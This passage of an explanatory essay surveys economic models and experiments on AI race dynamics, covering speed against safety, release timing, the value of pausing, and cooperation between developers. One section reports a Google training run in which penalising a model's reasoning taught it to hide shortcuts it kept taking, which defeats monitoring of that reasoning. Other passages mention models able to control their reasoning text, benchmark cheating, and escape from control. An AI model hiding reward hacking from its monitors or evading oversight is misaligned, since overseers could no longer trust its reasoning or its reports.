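where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. If state 1 leads by 0.2, it wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and 88 percent of the time when *m* is 10. As *m* grows, the state with the better performance becomes certain to win, as in the older model.

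More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety gives a larger chance of winning. Luck also changes how information affects safety. When two states learn who is ahead, they compete less if they are far apart but drastically cut safety if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. If chance plays a large part in who succeeds, Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information therefore gives AI companies little reason to hide their progress.

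In the Manhattan Project, the United States raced to build an atomic bomb without knowing how far Germany had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's remark, printed in Newsweek in 1947, that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail. Better information might have slowed that race, because one side was far ahead.

The model also covers a case in which the loser's system can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. Precautions then resemble a public good. Both sides take too few because each bears the burden of its own precautions while everyone shares the benefit.

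### Why firms may race for a prize that is not worth winning

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the worst possible result is worth zero, so the winner never regrets winning. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows for results worse than zero. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

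In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Above that level, competition reduces safety so much that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it stayed out of the race, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

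An example with invented numbers shows how it can be rational for firms to join a race they would all prefer not to happen. Suppose that a safe win is worth 100 to the winner, that a catastrophe is worth −200 to every firm, whoever causes it, and that the winner's system causes one 40 percent of the time. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which is worth 0. But if a rival wins, a firm faces the same danger with no chance of the prize, an outcome worth −80. With four equally strong firms, staying in the race is worth −65 on average and leaving is worth −80, so all four stay. A firm would do better by leaving only if its departure cut the risk from the others from 40 percent to below 32.5 percent.

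*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the popular version of this reasoning as "if we don't build it, then they will". In the invented example, each firm has good reason to accept this argument, but the result is disastrous if they all do. The argument depends on the firm believing that the others will carry on. If the other three were willing to stop, the firm would do better to stop too and get 0 than to build AGI alone at the same level of risk, with an expected result of −20.

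Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that this explains why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it and calling for regulation. A rule that slows everyone would free each firm from having to match its rivals. The model fits that behaviour, but so do simpler explanations. An executive may believe that only other companies' systems will be dangerous, or may expect regulation to burden smaller competitors most.

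In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger depends on the number of firms. With few competitors, firms can use the extra resources for safety as well as speed. Above the critical number of firms, more resources make AGI more dangerous. Restricting access to computing power could therefore reduce the danger when many firms are competing but increase it when few are. Nobody has measured the critical number for real AI companies, so we cannot tell from the model which case applies to the present race.

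### Releasing too early and waiting too long

Companies must also decide when to release a system they have built. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms over two periods. Each firm can release its product immediately, or test it during the first period and then decide whether to release it. A release reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm withdraws an unsafe product at the end of the period. If a firm releases first and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market afterwards, for example because it has learned from its users' data or because users find it hard to switch.

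Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe product earns a firm 1 in each period if the firm has the whole market, and an unsafe product costs it 1 in liability. Each product has a 52 percent chance of being unsafe, and the correlation between the two firms' risks is 0.5. A firm that releases early on its own loses 0.04 on average in the first period (0.48 − 0.52). If testing is perfect, waiting one period removes all the danger, and the firms would earn the most in total if both waited. Under Choi and colleagues' formulas, the outcome depends on how much of the market the first mover keeps.

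| Share the first mover keeps | Gain from being first | What the firms do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.14 | Both release early |
| 60% | 0.036 | Both release early or both wait |
| 55% | 0.018 | Both wait |

The gain is the extra market share multiplied by the roughly 36 percent chance that both products are safe. In the first row, this gain far exceeds the expected loss of 0.04, so both firms release an untested product that is more likely than not to be unsafe, even though a perfect test was available.

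In the second row, fear of missing out can determine whether a firm releases early. If the rival waits, the gain of 0.036 is too small to justify a loss of 0.04. If the rival releases early, the two firms split the market and the loss, so each firm loses only 0.02 and an early release becomes worthwhile. Each firm's best choice is therefore to do what it expects the other to do.

In this model, developers are more likely to rush when their technology is similar. A first mover's extra market share is valuable only if its rival's product is also safe, which happens more often when the products are alike. Shared flaws therefore strengthen the incentive to release early, and they also make it more likely that all systems fail at once.

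Competition can also make firms more cautious. If the two technologies are very similar, each firm can learn from the other's release whether its own product is safe, so when testing is imperfect, each may wait for the other to go first. Suppose that the risks are identical, tests catch 80 percent of unsafe products, the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market and the chance of danger is 59 percent. Neither firm releases early, although they would earn more in total if one did. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. It costs the firms money but does not endanger the public. If a catastrophe would harm society enough, the best outcome in the model is usually for both firms to wait.

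Liability alone may not be enough to stop firms from rushing to release products. It can give a single firm the right incentives if the firm's share of the harm matches its share of the benefits. For example, suppose society would lose 30 from an unsafe product, and a safe one would bring consumers 2 for every 1 of profit. The firm would get a third of the benefits, so it should be liable for a third of the harm, or 10. Two competing firms with the same liability may still release too early, because each wants to take market share from the other.

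Two of the model's assumptions limit how well it applies to catastrophic risk. It assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, which is realistic for a chatbot but not for an open-weight model or a system that has escaped human control. It also assumes that firms can only decide when to release a product, and cannot spend more to make it safer.

### An experiment with paid players

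The models describe what calculating firms would do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

Pairs of participants played companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose a safe move, which took them one step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's earlier moves and progress. If both played safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, and if both played unsafe, each earned 2. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied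 players split the prize.

A winner who had made unsafe moves could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the game. If they had always played unsafe, they faced the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. If they had played unsafe half the time, they faced half that risk. The loser faced no risk of a setback.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people who were generally more willing to take risks, as measured by a choice of gambles, to play less safely. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that people had not behaved as their original model predicted.

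| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe moves from round 2 | Participants from South Africa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 43% |

People played unsafe more often in the 10 percent group, but that is weak evidence that the lower risk caused this. The researchers ran the groups at different times and with different mixes of nationalities, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for other factors.

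The lack of a difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups is less surprising than it looks, because a single unsafe move in a nine-round game carries a setback risk of about 7 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second. Against an opponent who always plays safe, that one move wins the whole prize instead of half, so a little unsafe play was a good bet even in the most dangerous group.

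Fernández Domingos and Han then ran what they describe as an exploratory analysis to look for other patterns. The clearest was that people were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high in that case. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either move, that would raise the chance of an unsafe one from 50 to about 70 percent. People who started with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe later.

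The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, each extra step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third if both players had just played safe. This effect was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the regression left out participants' first moves. If the participant's own last move had been unsafe, each extra step behind was instead estimated to lower the odds. In the preregistered model, the effects of the opponent's last move and of position in the race both fell just short of significance.

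Such a game can show that people tend to match a rival's risky choices even when the rival is an anonymous stranger and only a few pounds are at stake. It cannot show how much competition increases risk-taking, because every participant had a rival. A comparison with people who developed the same technology alone would have tested that directly. The game also cannot show whether one player's move caused the other's, because each player's previous move was partly a response to earlier ones.

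Companies could be either safer or more reckless than these players. A board can consult engineers and lawyers before a decision, and a company that expects to be in business for decades has a reputation to lose. But a company has investors who may punish delay, and its failures can hurt people outside the company. Setbacks in the game hurt only the winner, so the game did not test whether people would endanger others to win.

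### When competition makes developers safer

Customers give developers a reason to compete on safety as well as speed. A business that uses an AI agent loses money if the agent deletes the wrong file. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI to other firms. In the model, the provider can charge more for a safer system, and competition among those firms generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. The model covers competition among one provider's customers, so it does not show that a race between frontier developers has the same effect.

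OpenAI and Anthropic did best in Gray Swan's results on cheating. Both compete hard for business customers, which fits the idea that customers reward reliability. But Google competes for the same customers and did much worse, so developers under similar commercial pressure can still perform very differently.

Customers' interests also cover only part of the danger. A customer who picks a slightly safer model gets the full benefit of fewer deleted files, but almost none of the benefit of a slightly lower chance of a pandemic. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* deals only with errors of lower impact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains why markets do worse when harm falls on third parties, or is delayed or hard to trace. Economists call harm that falls on others a negative externality. The danger of a catastrophe is largely a hazard externality, which developers do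 not weigh in their own decisions, however strongly they compete for customers.

Reputation could do more to make developers careful, since even people who never use a company's products can turn against it after an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, reports that concern for reputation can lead firms to take more care when buyers cannot judge safety for themselves. But the effect weakens as the number of competitors grows or their products become more alike, so reputation is a weak incentive in a close race between similar AI systems. Reputation also works best when small accidents come before large ones, because people cannot punish a developer for a danger they have not seen.

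The evidence on liability is mixed too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that traditional economic models find surprisingly little interaction between liability and the number of competitors. In practice, higher liability has sometimes had little or no effect on product safety. Liability is also limited in a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A company with $500 billion that caused $10 trillion of harm could pay for at most 5 percent of it.

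Self-interest can also restrain a developer without any help from customers or courts. A developer that fears a disaster more than a rival's success has a reason to be careful even if care makes it lose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is what low enmity means. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* gives a rule for the general case. A developer should move resources from safety to capabilities only if

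(proportional fall in its chance of being safe) / (proportional rise in its chance of winning) < (proportional loss if the rival wins)

The proportional loss of safety a developer should accept for a better chance of winning depends on how much less it values a rival's safe success than its own, and on how safe it expects the rival to be. Suppose two developers have equal chances of winning, and each is 80 percent likely to build a safe system. One could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent by cutting safety. If it values the rival's safe success at 90 percent of its own, it should accept no less than about a 79.3 percent chance of its own system being safe. If it puts no value on the rival's success, it should accept a chance as low as 72.7 percent.

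Distrust has a similar effect to enmity. If the developer still values the rival's success at 90 percent but thinks the rival is only 40 percent likely to be safe, it should accept a cut in its own chance of being safe to 76 percent. A much safer rival has the opposite effect. A developer that is 60 percent likely to be safe would do better to lose to a rival that is 90 percent likely to be safe.

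Developers' incentive to be careful depends heavily on what they believe about one another, and those beliefs may be badly wrong. Each frontier company has reasons to think itself the most responsible, and American officials who want to beat China often regard a Chinese win as a disaster in itself. A developer that overestimates how reckless its rivals are will take risks it would refuse if it knew the truth. Evidence that a rival is careful could therefore make a developer safer, but a developer that learns the rival has nearly caught up could become more reckless.

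## How timing and chance change the risk

Competition makes advanced AI arrive sooner, but this adds danger only if people would have used the extra time to prepare. Suppose researchers need ten years of work to learn how to control a very capable system. A system that arrives after six years of that work is more dangerous than one that arrives after nine. But if the research stopped in year six, the extra three years would not make the later system any safer, and people would spend them exposed to the AI systems that already existed. Similarly, a two-year delay helps if governments use it to train inspectors rather than argue.

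The date of a breakthrough also determines how much computing power developers have. If chips are scarce at the time, developers can run only a few copies of the new system and test few ideas for improving it. With ten times as many chips, the same system could spread and improve much faster, which would leave less time to notice problems.

### Danger per month and danger per step

State hazard is danger that builds up for as long as a system is in use, because criminals have more time to misuse it and there is more time in which it could escape. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose behaviour nobody has seen before. A developer takes on step hazard once for each gain in capability, however long it then keeps the system. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, traces the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

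If nobody learns anything about safety along the way, going faster reduces the total danger. Suppose that state hazard is 1 percent a month and that reaching the next level of capability adds a step hazard of 10 percent in total. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

If the developer takes 20 months, *H* is 0.30 and the probability is 26 percent. If it takes 10 months, *H* is 0.20 and the probability is 18 percent. The case for delay therefore depends on people using the time to make AI safer.

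### What a month of delay is worth

The economist Li Gan built this trade-off into a model of competing developers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period. It starts when AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. At each moment,

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

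Here *h* is the state hazard at the current capability level, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Both *h* and *k* rise with capability. Safety research adds 0.086 to *S* every month, so a year of it cuts all later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the cumulative hazard is 1.39, which gives a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If the industry pauses for a year at the start, while safety research continues and the stock of chips stays the same, the pause adds 0.02 of state hazard. But the knowledge gained cuts the hazard of the remaining period from 1.39 to 0.49. The total is then 0.51, which gives a 40 percent probability of catastrophe.

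If nobody learned anything during that year, the pause would only add exposure, and the probability would rise slightly to 76 percent. The same pause halfway up the capability scale would raise it to about 87 percent, because by then AI systems are more than 20 times as dangerous to have in use.

Gan calls the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month". At full racing speed, a month of extra knowledge lowers the hazard by 0.108 and a month of extra exposure raises it by 0.026, a net reduction of about 0.083. That lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. If nobody learned anything from safety research, the value of a month would be negative at every speed, and even developers who coordinated perfectly would have no reason to slow down.

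### Why a racing developer refuses the month

A developer accepts another month of delay only if the value of a month exceeds a certain hurdle. For three racing developers, the hurdle has these parts:

| Part of the hurdle | Percent a month |
| --- | --- |
| Discounting | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | 7.50 |
| Total | 8.25 |

Discounting means that a developer values profits 3 percent less for each year they are delayed. If all three developers had to slow down together, this would be the only cost of waiting, and they would accept any month of delay that cut the hazard by more than 0.25 percent.

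A developer that slows down alone loses 2.75 percent of its expected payoff, 0.25 percent through discounting and 2.5 percent because its chance of winning the commercial prize falls. It also cuts the industry's hazard by only a third as much as all three developers could together. The value of a month must therefore be three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent, before waiting alone is worthwhile. Of this, 0.25 points are the discounting that everyone faces, 0.50 points are the rest of the tripled discounting, and 7.50 points are the tripled loss from the lower chance of winning.

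The table shows what happens in the model when developers race and when a common rule sets the same speed for all of them.

| Case | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Developers choose separately, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
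| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

After 69 months, even a share of 0.06 percent would be more computing power than each developer owned at the start, because Gan assumes that the stock of chips doubles every six months whatever the developers do. By then they would have nearly 3,000 times as many chips. Investors would be unlikely to pay for nearly six years of such growth while capabilities hardly improved. The common rule in the model also maximises the developers' joint profits without counting the effects on customers, who would wait longer for better AI, or on everyone else whom a catastrophe would hurt.

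### How far to trust these numbers

Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. The figure is that group's judgement about one scenario and isn't based on data. The group also judged that a strict safety regime would cut the probability to 40 percent, and Gan chose the speed of safety learning so that a one-year pause would have the same effect. The model therefore provides no evidence about whether a pause would help that much.

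Gan did not measure the 7.5 percent either. The model assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and Gan set the strength of the contest to produce that choice. The result implies that a developer one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. Those odds are plausible, but nobody has tested them.

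With a full-speed probability of 25 percent, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. The value of a month for racing developers falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent, and the contest matters less. Gan measures the contest's importance by removing it and the hazard externality one at a time, in both possible orders, and averaging the results. By this measure, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule in the baseline and 44 percent in the milder case.

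The fit fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. A month of delay then reduces the risk so little that discounting and the hazard externality lead developers to spend more than half their computing power on research even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for a catastrophe, which is below this limit. Gan replies that those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the probability in the model should be higher.

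The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because the same danger is then concentrated in fewer months and moving quickly avoids more exposure. It fails too if state hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the total, or if a one-year pause would still leave a risk above about 49 percent. Racing is still dangerous under these conditions. For example, if the contest stays as strong as in the baseline and the takeoff period lasts nine months at the reference speed, developers race at the highest speed the model allows, and the risk is 77 percent.

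### The case for an earlier date

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a safe superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing, so each year of delay could mean millions of avoidable deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal without treatment.

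Bostrom's simplest calculation considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would increase average life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97 percent.

Few people face a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research continues, Bostrom's formula says to wait until the risk has fallen to

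(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where *m*₀ is today's yearly death rate, *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50 percent.

| Fall in risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

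Very slow progress on safety favours launching immediately, because many people would die while waiting for a small improvement. If progress is very fast, a short delay can remove nearly all the danger.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. If risk falls by 20 percent a year, someone with eight years left to live should accept a 36 percent risk at launch, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk is below 7 percent. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier date, since many of them are old or ill.

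Another argument comes from *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), an economics paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner that Philip Trammell later helped to revise. It suggests that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which it can already build weapons that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve the odds of long-term survival, even if it raised the danger for a while. This argument concerns state hazard, and it is much weaker if the faster growth comes from AI whose step hazard is large, because taking a step sooner doesn't shorten a society's exposure to it.

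Charles Jones (2024) asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might destroy humanity in any given year. The answer depends heavily on how much people value extra wealth once they are rich. If they value it little, they shouldn't risk their lives for it. Jones finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also helps them live longer, which is the benefit Bostrom's argument depends on.

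### The case for a later date

Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, and including them can reverse its advice on timing. A preface to the online version says he originally planned to include an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk but left it out because of length.

Suppose that AI carries a 10 percent risk today and that research cuts this risk by a tenth every year. Under Bostrom's formula, which counts only existing people, the best choice is to launch immediately. Suppose instead that the aim is to maximize humanity's chance of long-term survival, and that other disasters have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year until AI can prevent them. The best delay is then about 22 years, when the risk from AI falls below 1 percent. If other disasters have a 0.5 percent chance each year, the best delay is about seven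 and a half years, and the risk at launch is 4.5 percent. Binder, who weighed AI risk against background danger in a similar way, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

Even someone who counts only existing people should often prefer delay if the risk is high. With about 8 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. If a safe AI would end nearly all deaths at once, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 points. In Gan's baseline, the common rule delays AI by 51 months, during which about 260 million people would die, and lowers the risk by 69 points. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that reduction would save about 5.5 billion lives on average. The choice is much closer when the starting risk is 5 percent, because even eliminating it would justify a delay of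 only about six and a half years.

In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's practical advice, which is more cautious than the 97 percent figure suggests, is to move quickly until a very capable system exists and then be ready to pause for months or a few years before using it widely. During the pause, researchers could study the real system and use it to help with safety work, so Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, followed by slower gains.

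An early pause is better by Gan's estimates instead. Ignoring any growth in chips, a one-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would lower cumulative hazard by about 0.11. A pause halfway up the capability scale would lower it by only about 0.035, because less danger lies ahead and waiting is more dangerous by then. Gan reaches a different conclusion from Bostrom because Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout. Research would have to be about twice as productive at the halfway point for a pause there to lower hazard as much as one at the start. Bostrom's "safety windfall" could easily be that large, but it is still a guess about systems that don't exist.

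### Does a pause store up faster progress?

If chip factories keep working during a pause, developers will have more computing power when it ends. Strategists call this unused capacity an overhang. Bostrom warns that it could lead to explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress, and that people would have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems.

Under Gan's equations, if the number of chips doubles every six months, developers would have four times as many after a year's pause, and research would go twice as fast as at the start of the takeoff period. The period would take about 11 months instead of 18, so a 12-month pause would delay its end by only five months. The probability of catastrophe would be about 52 percent, compared with 40 percent if the stock of chips had not grown. The pause still helps, but the overhang cancels about a third of its benefit. The real loss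 could be larger, because the model includes only one added danger from a sudden jump in capability, which is that people have less time to learn than if the same gain were spread over a year.

The argument depends on how much progress comes from chips. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan's figures cover only Anthropic, but an employee of the evaluation group METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), also attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration to more efficient use of computing power.

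This weakens the simplest version of the overhang argument, in which, after a pause, developers run the same methods on far more chips. But the largest models may still depend on scale. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, and that the most capable ones may have used more.

Chips also help researchers find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work. In the formula Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

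labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Four times as much computing power would therefore make progress about 1.9 times as fast with the same researchers, close to the doubling in Gan's model. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Many new methods also work better in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. Researchers who found such a method during a pause might not realise how powerful it was until they could use it in a large training run.

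What builds up during a pause therefore depends on what the pause forbids. If it bans only large training runs, researchers can keep improving their algorithms, and Kaplan's evidence suggests that these unused ideas could matter more than the unused chips. If it also stops research on algorithms, fewer ideas build up, but the unused chips remain. A limit on the number of chips would address the chip problem, as would rules that let developers resume only gradually.

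### A training accident at Google

Even if the date is well chosen, the risk still depends partly on chance. AI models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, often with the help of other AI systems, to catch misbehaviour. In training, developers penalise shortcuts that fool the scoring system. But if the penalty also depends on what a model writes in its reasoning, training can teach the model to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

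Google made this mistake by accident in a small training run, as Dragan and Popa describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

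If the signs in the solutions track real shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who had judged the model only by its reasoning would have thought training was working. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though it comes from one small experiment.

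Google was lucky that the mistake affected a small run that was not part of any product. The same mistake in the training of a leading model, where monitoring matters most, could have disabled one of the main ways to catch dangerous behaviour. Developers can reduce this risk. Google says it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and a developer that checks its training code and compares runs will catch more errors of this kind. Competitive pressure to skip those checks would make everyone depend more on luck.

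### Luck in design and in warnings

Developers can read a model's reasoning only because the design that happened to succeed puts it in words. They adopted written reasoning largely because it improved performance. If a system that reasoned in long strings of numbers had worked better, they would have had a strong reason to build that instead, and they could not simply have read its plans.

Designs also differ in ways that nobody notices at first. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually able to control what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model hide its intentions. No benchmark for this ability existed when Google released the model. According to Cheng, Gemini models generally have more of this ability than OpenAI's models. Some developers' models may therefore be safer than others partly because of technical choices that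 the developers made for other reasons.

Luck could also decide who arrives first. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) treats the date of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, as random. It starts from a standard equation for research,

growth in AI = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where *A* is the level of AI technology and *E* is research effort. The number β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ reflects how much extra effort helps. Once AI systems do all the research, effort grows in proportion to *A*. If λ is larger than β, progress then becomes faster and faster. If λ is larger than β by exactly 1, for example, a lucky idea that puts a developer 10 percent ahead brings the explosion about 9 percent closer. On a five-year path, that is more than five months, a larger lead than the leading developers had over each other in late 2026.

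Such equations deserve caution. In 1960, three researchers fitted a similar curve to the world's population and calculated that the population would become infinite on November 13, 2026.

Whether a warning comes before a catastrophe is also partly luck. If small accidents are nine times as likely as catastrophes, there is a 90 percent chance that a small accident comes first. If developers prevent most small accidents but not the causes of catastrophes, the two could become equally likely, and the chance of a warning would then fall to 50 percent. Systems that rarely misbehave in everyday use are safer in most respects, but people may get less warning of a rare and serious flaw in them.

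A developer can also be reckless without anyone noticing. A company that takes a 10 percent risk of catastrophe will avoid one nine times out of ten, and may then look as responsible as a careful rival. If it also reached the market sooner, investors might reward it for taking the risk.

Warnings are most useful when they come early. In Gan's baseline, developers moving at full speed take about 15 months to cross the first half of the capability scale and about three months to cross the second half, which contains three quarters of the danger. If their first clear warning came at the halfway point, they would have about three months to respond.

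## Whether developers can slow down by their own choice

In Gan's model, a racing developer refuses a month of delay that would make the whole industry safer. But each developer there chooses one speed and keeps it, whereas real companies watch their rivals and can change speed at any time. If one slows down, the others might follow. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and try to explain why two firms that both want to slow down might fail to do it. In a later paper, they work out when such firms would succeed.

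### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or how well prepared institutions are, rises at a steady rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below it. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any time.

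Racing means going at full speed whatever happens. When two firms are level, pacing means moving up with the threshold at speed *g*. If one firm is ahead, it slows down or stops until the other catches up, and then both pace.

A firm's profit at any moment is

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

A developer's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. Each developer's profit grows by α − β a year if both race, and by only *g* times that amount if both pace.

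Suppose, with invented numbers, that *g* is 0.5, α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, so that α − β is 0.04. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r* of 10 percent a year, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant *h*. For two firms that start level at the threshold, the value of each course, in multiples of today's yearly profit, is

racing = 1/(r + h − (α − β)) = 1/(0.06 + h)

pacing = 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/0.08 = 12.5

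These are equal when *h* is (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 2 percent a year. Pacing cuts profit growth from 4 to 2 percent a year, so it is worthwhile if it avoids a hazard of more than 2 percent a year.

Below that level, the firms would race even if they could sign a binding agreement to slow down, because racing makes both of them richer on average. The public might see this very differently, since a hazard of 1.9 percent a year adds up to a 17 percent chance of disaster over ten years. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their profits, and note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also weighed society's losses.

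### Why the better outcome may not happen

If the hazard is 3 percent a year, both firms do better when both pace, but each would do better still by racing while the other kept pacing.

| This firm | Its rival | Value to this firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paces | Paces | 12.5 |
| Races | Races | 11.1 |
| Races | Keeps pacing | 16.7 |

If the firms could not see each other's progress, both would be tempted by the last row. When they can see it, a firm that speeds up soon faces a rival that has done the same, and gets 11.1 instead of 16.7. The rival might race only until it catches up, or it might race forever as a punishment. Either response can keep both firms pacing as long as the hazard is at least 2 percent, which is also the level at which pacing becomes better for both firms together.

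Even so, the firms may choose not to slow down. If a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens, by slowing down it gains a short safe period at most and loses its lead. A leader at the threshold that slows from full speed to *g* gives up (1 − *g*)α of profit growth, which is 5 percent a year here. It will slow down against a rival determined to race only if the hazard is higher than that. A follower that slows down does not reduce the danger, because the danger depends only on the leader's position.

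| Hazard above the threshold | Which of the two strategies can last |
| --- | --- |
| Below 2% a year | Only racing |
| 2% to 5% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Only pacing |

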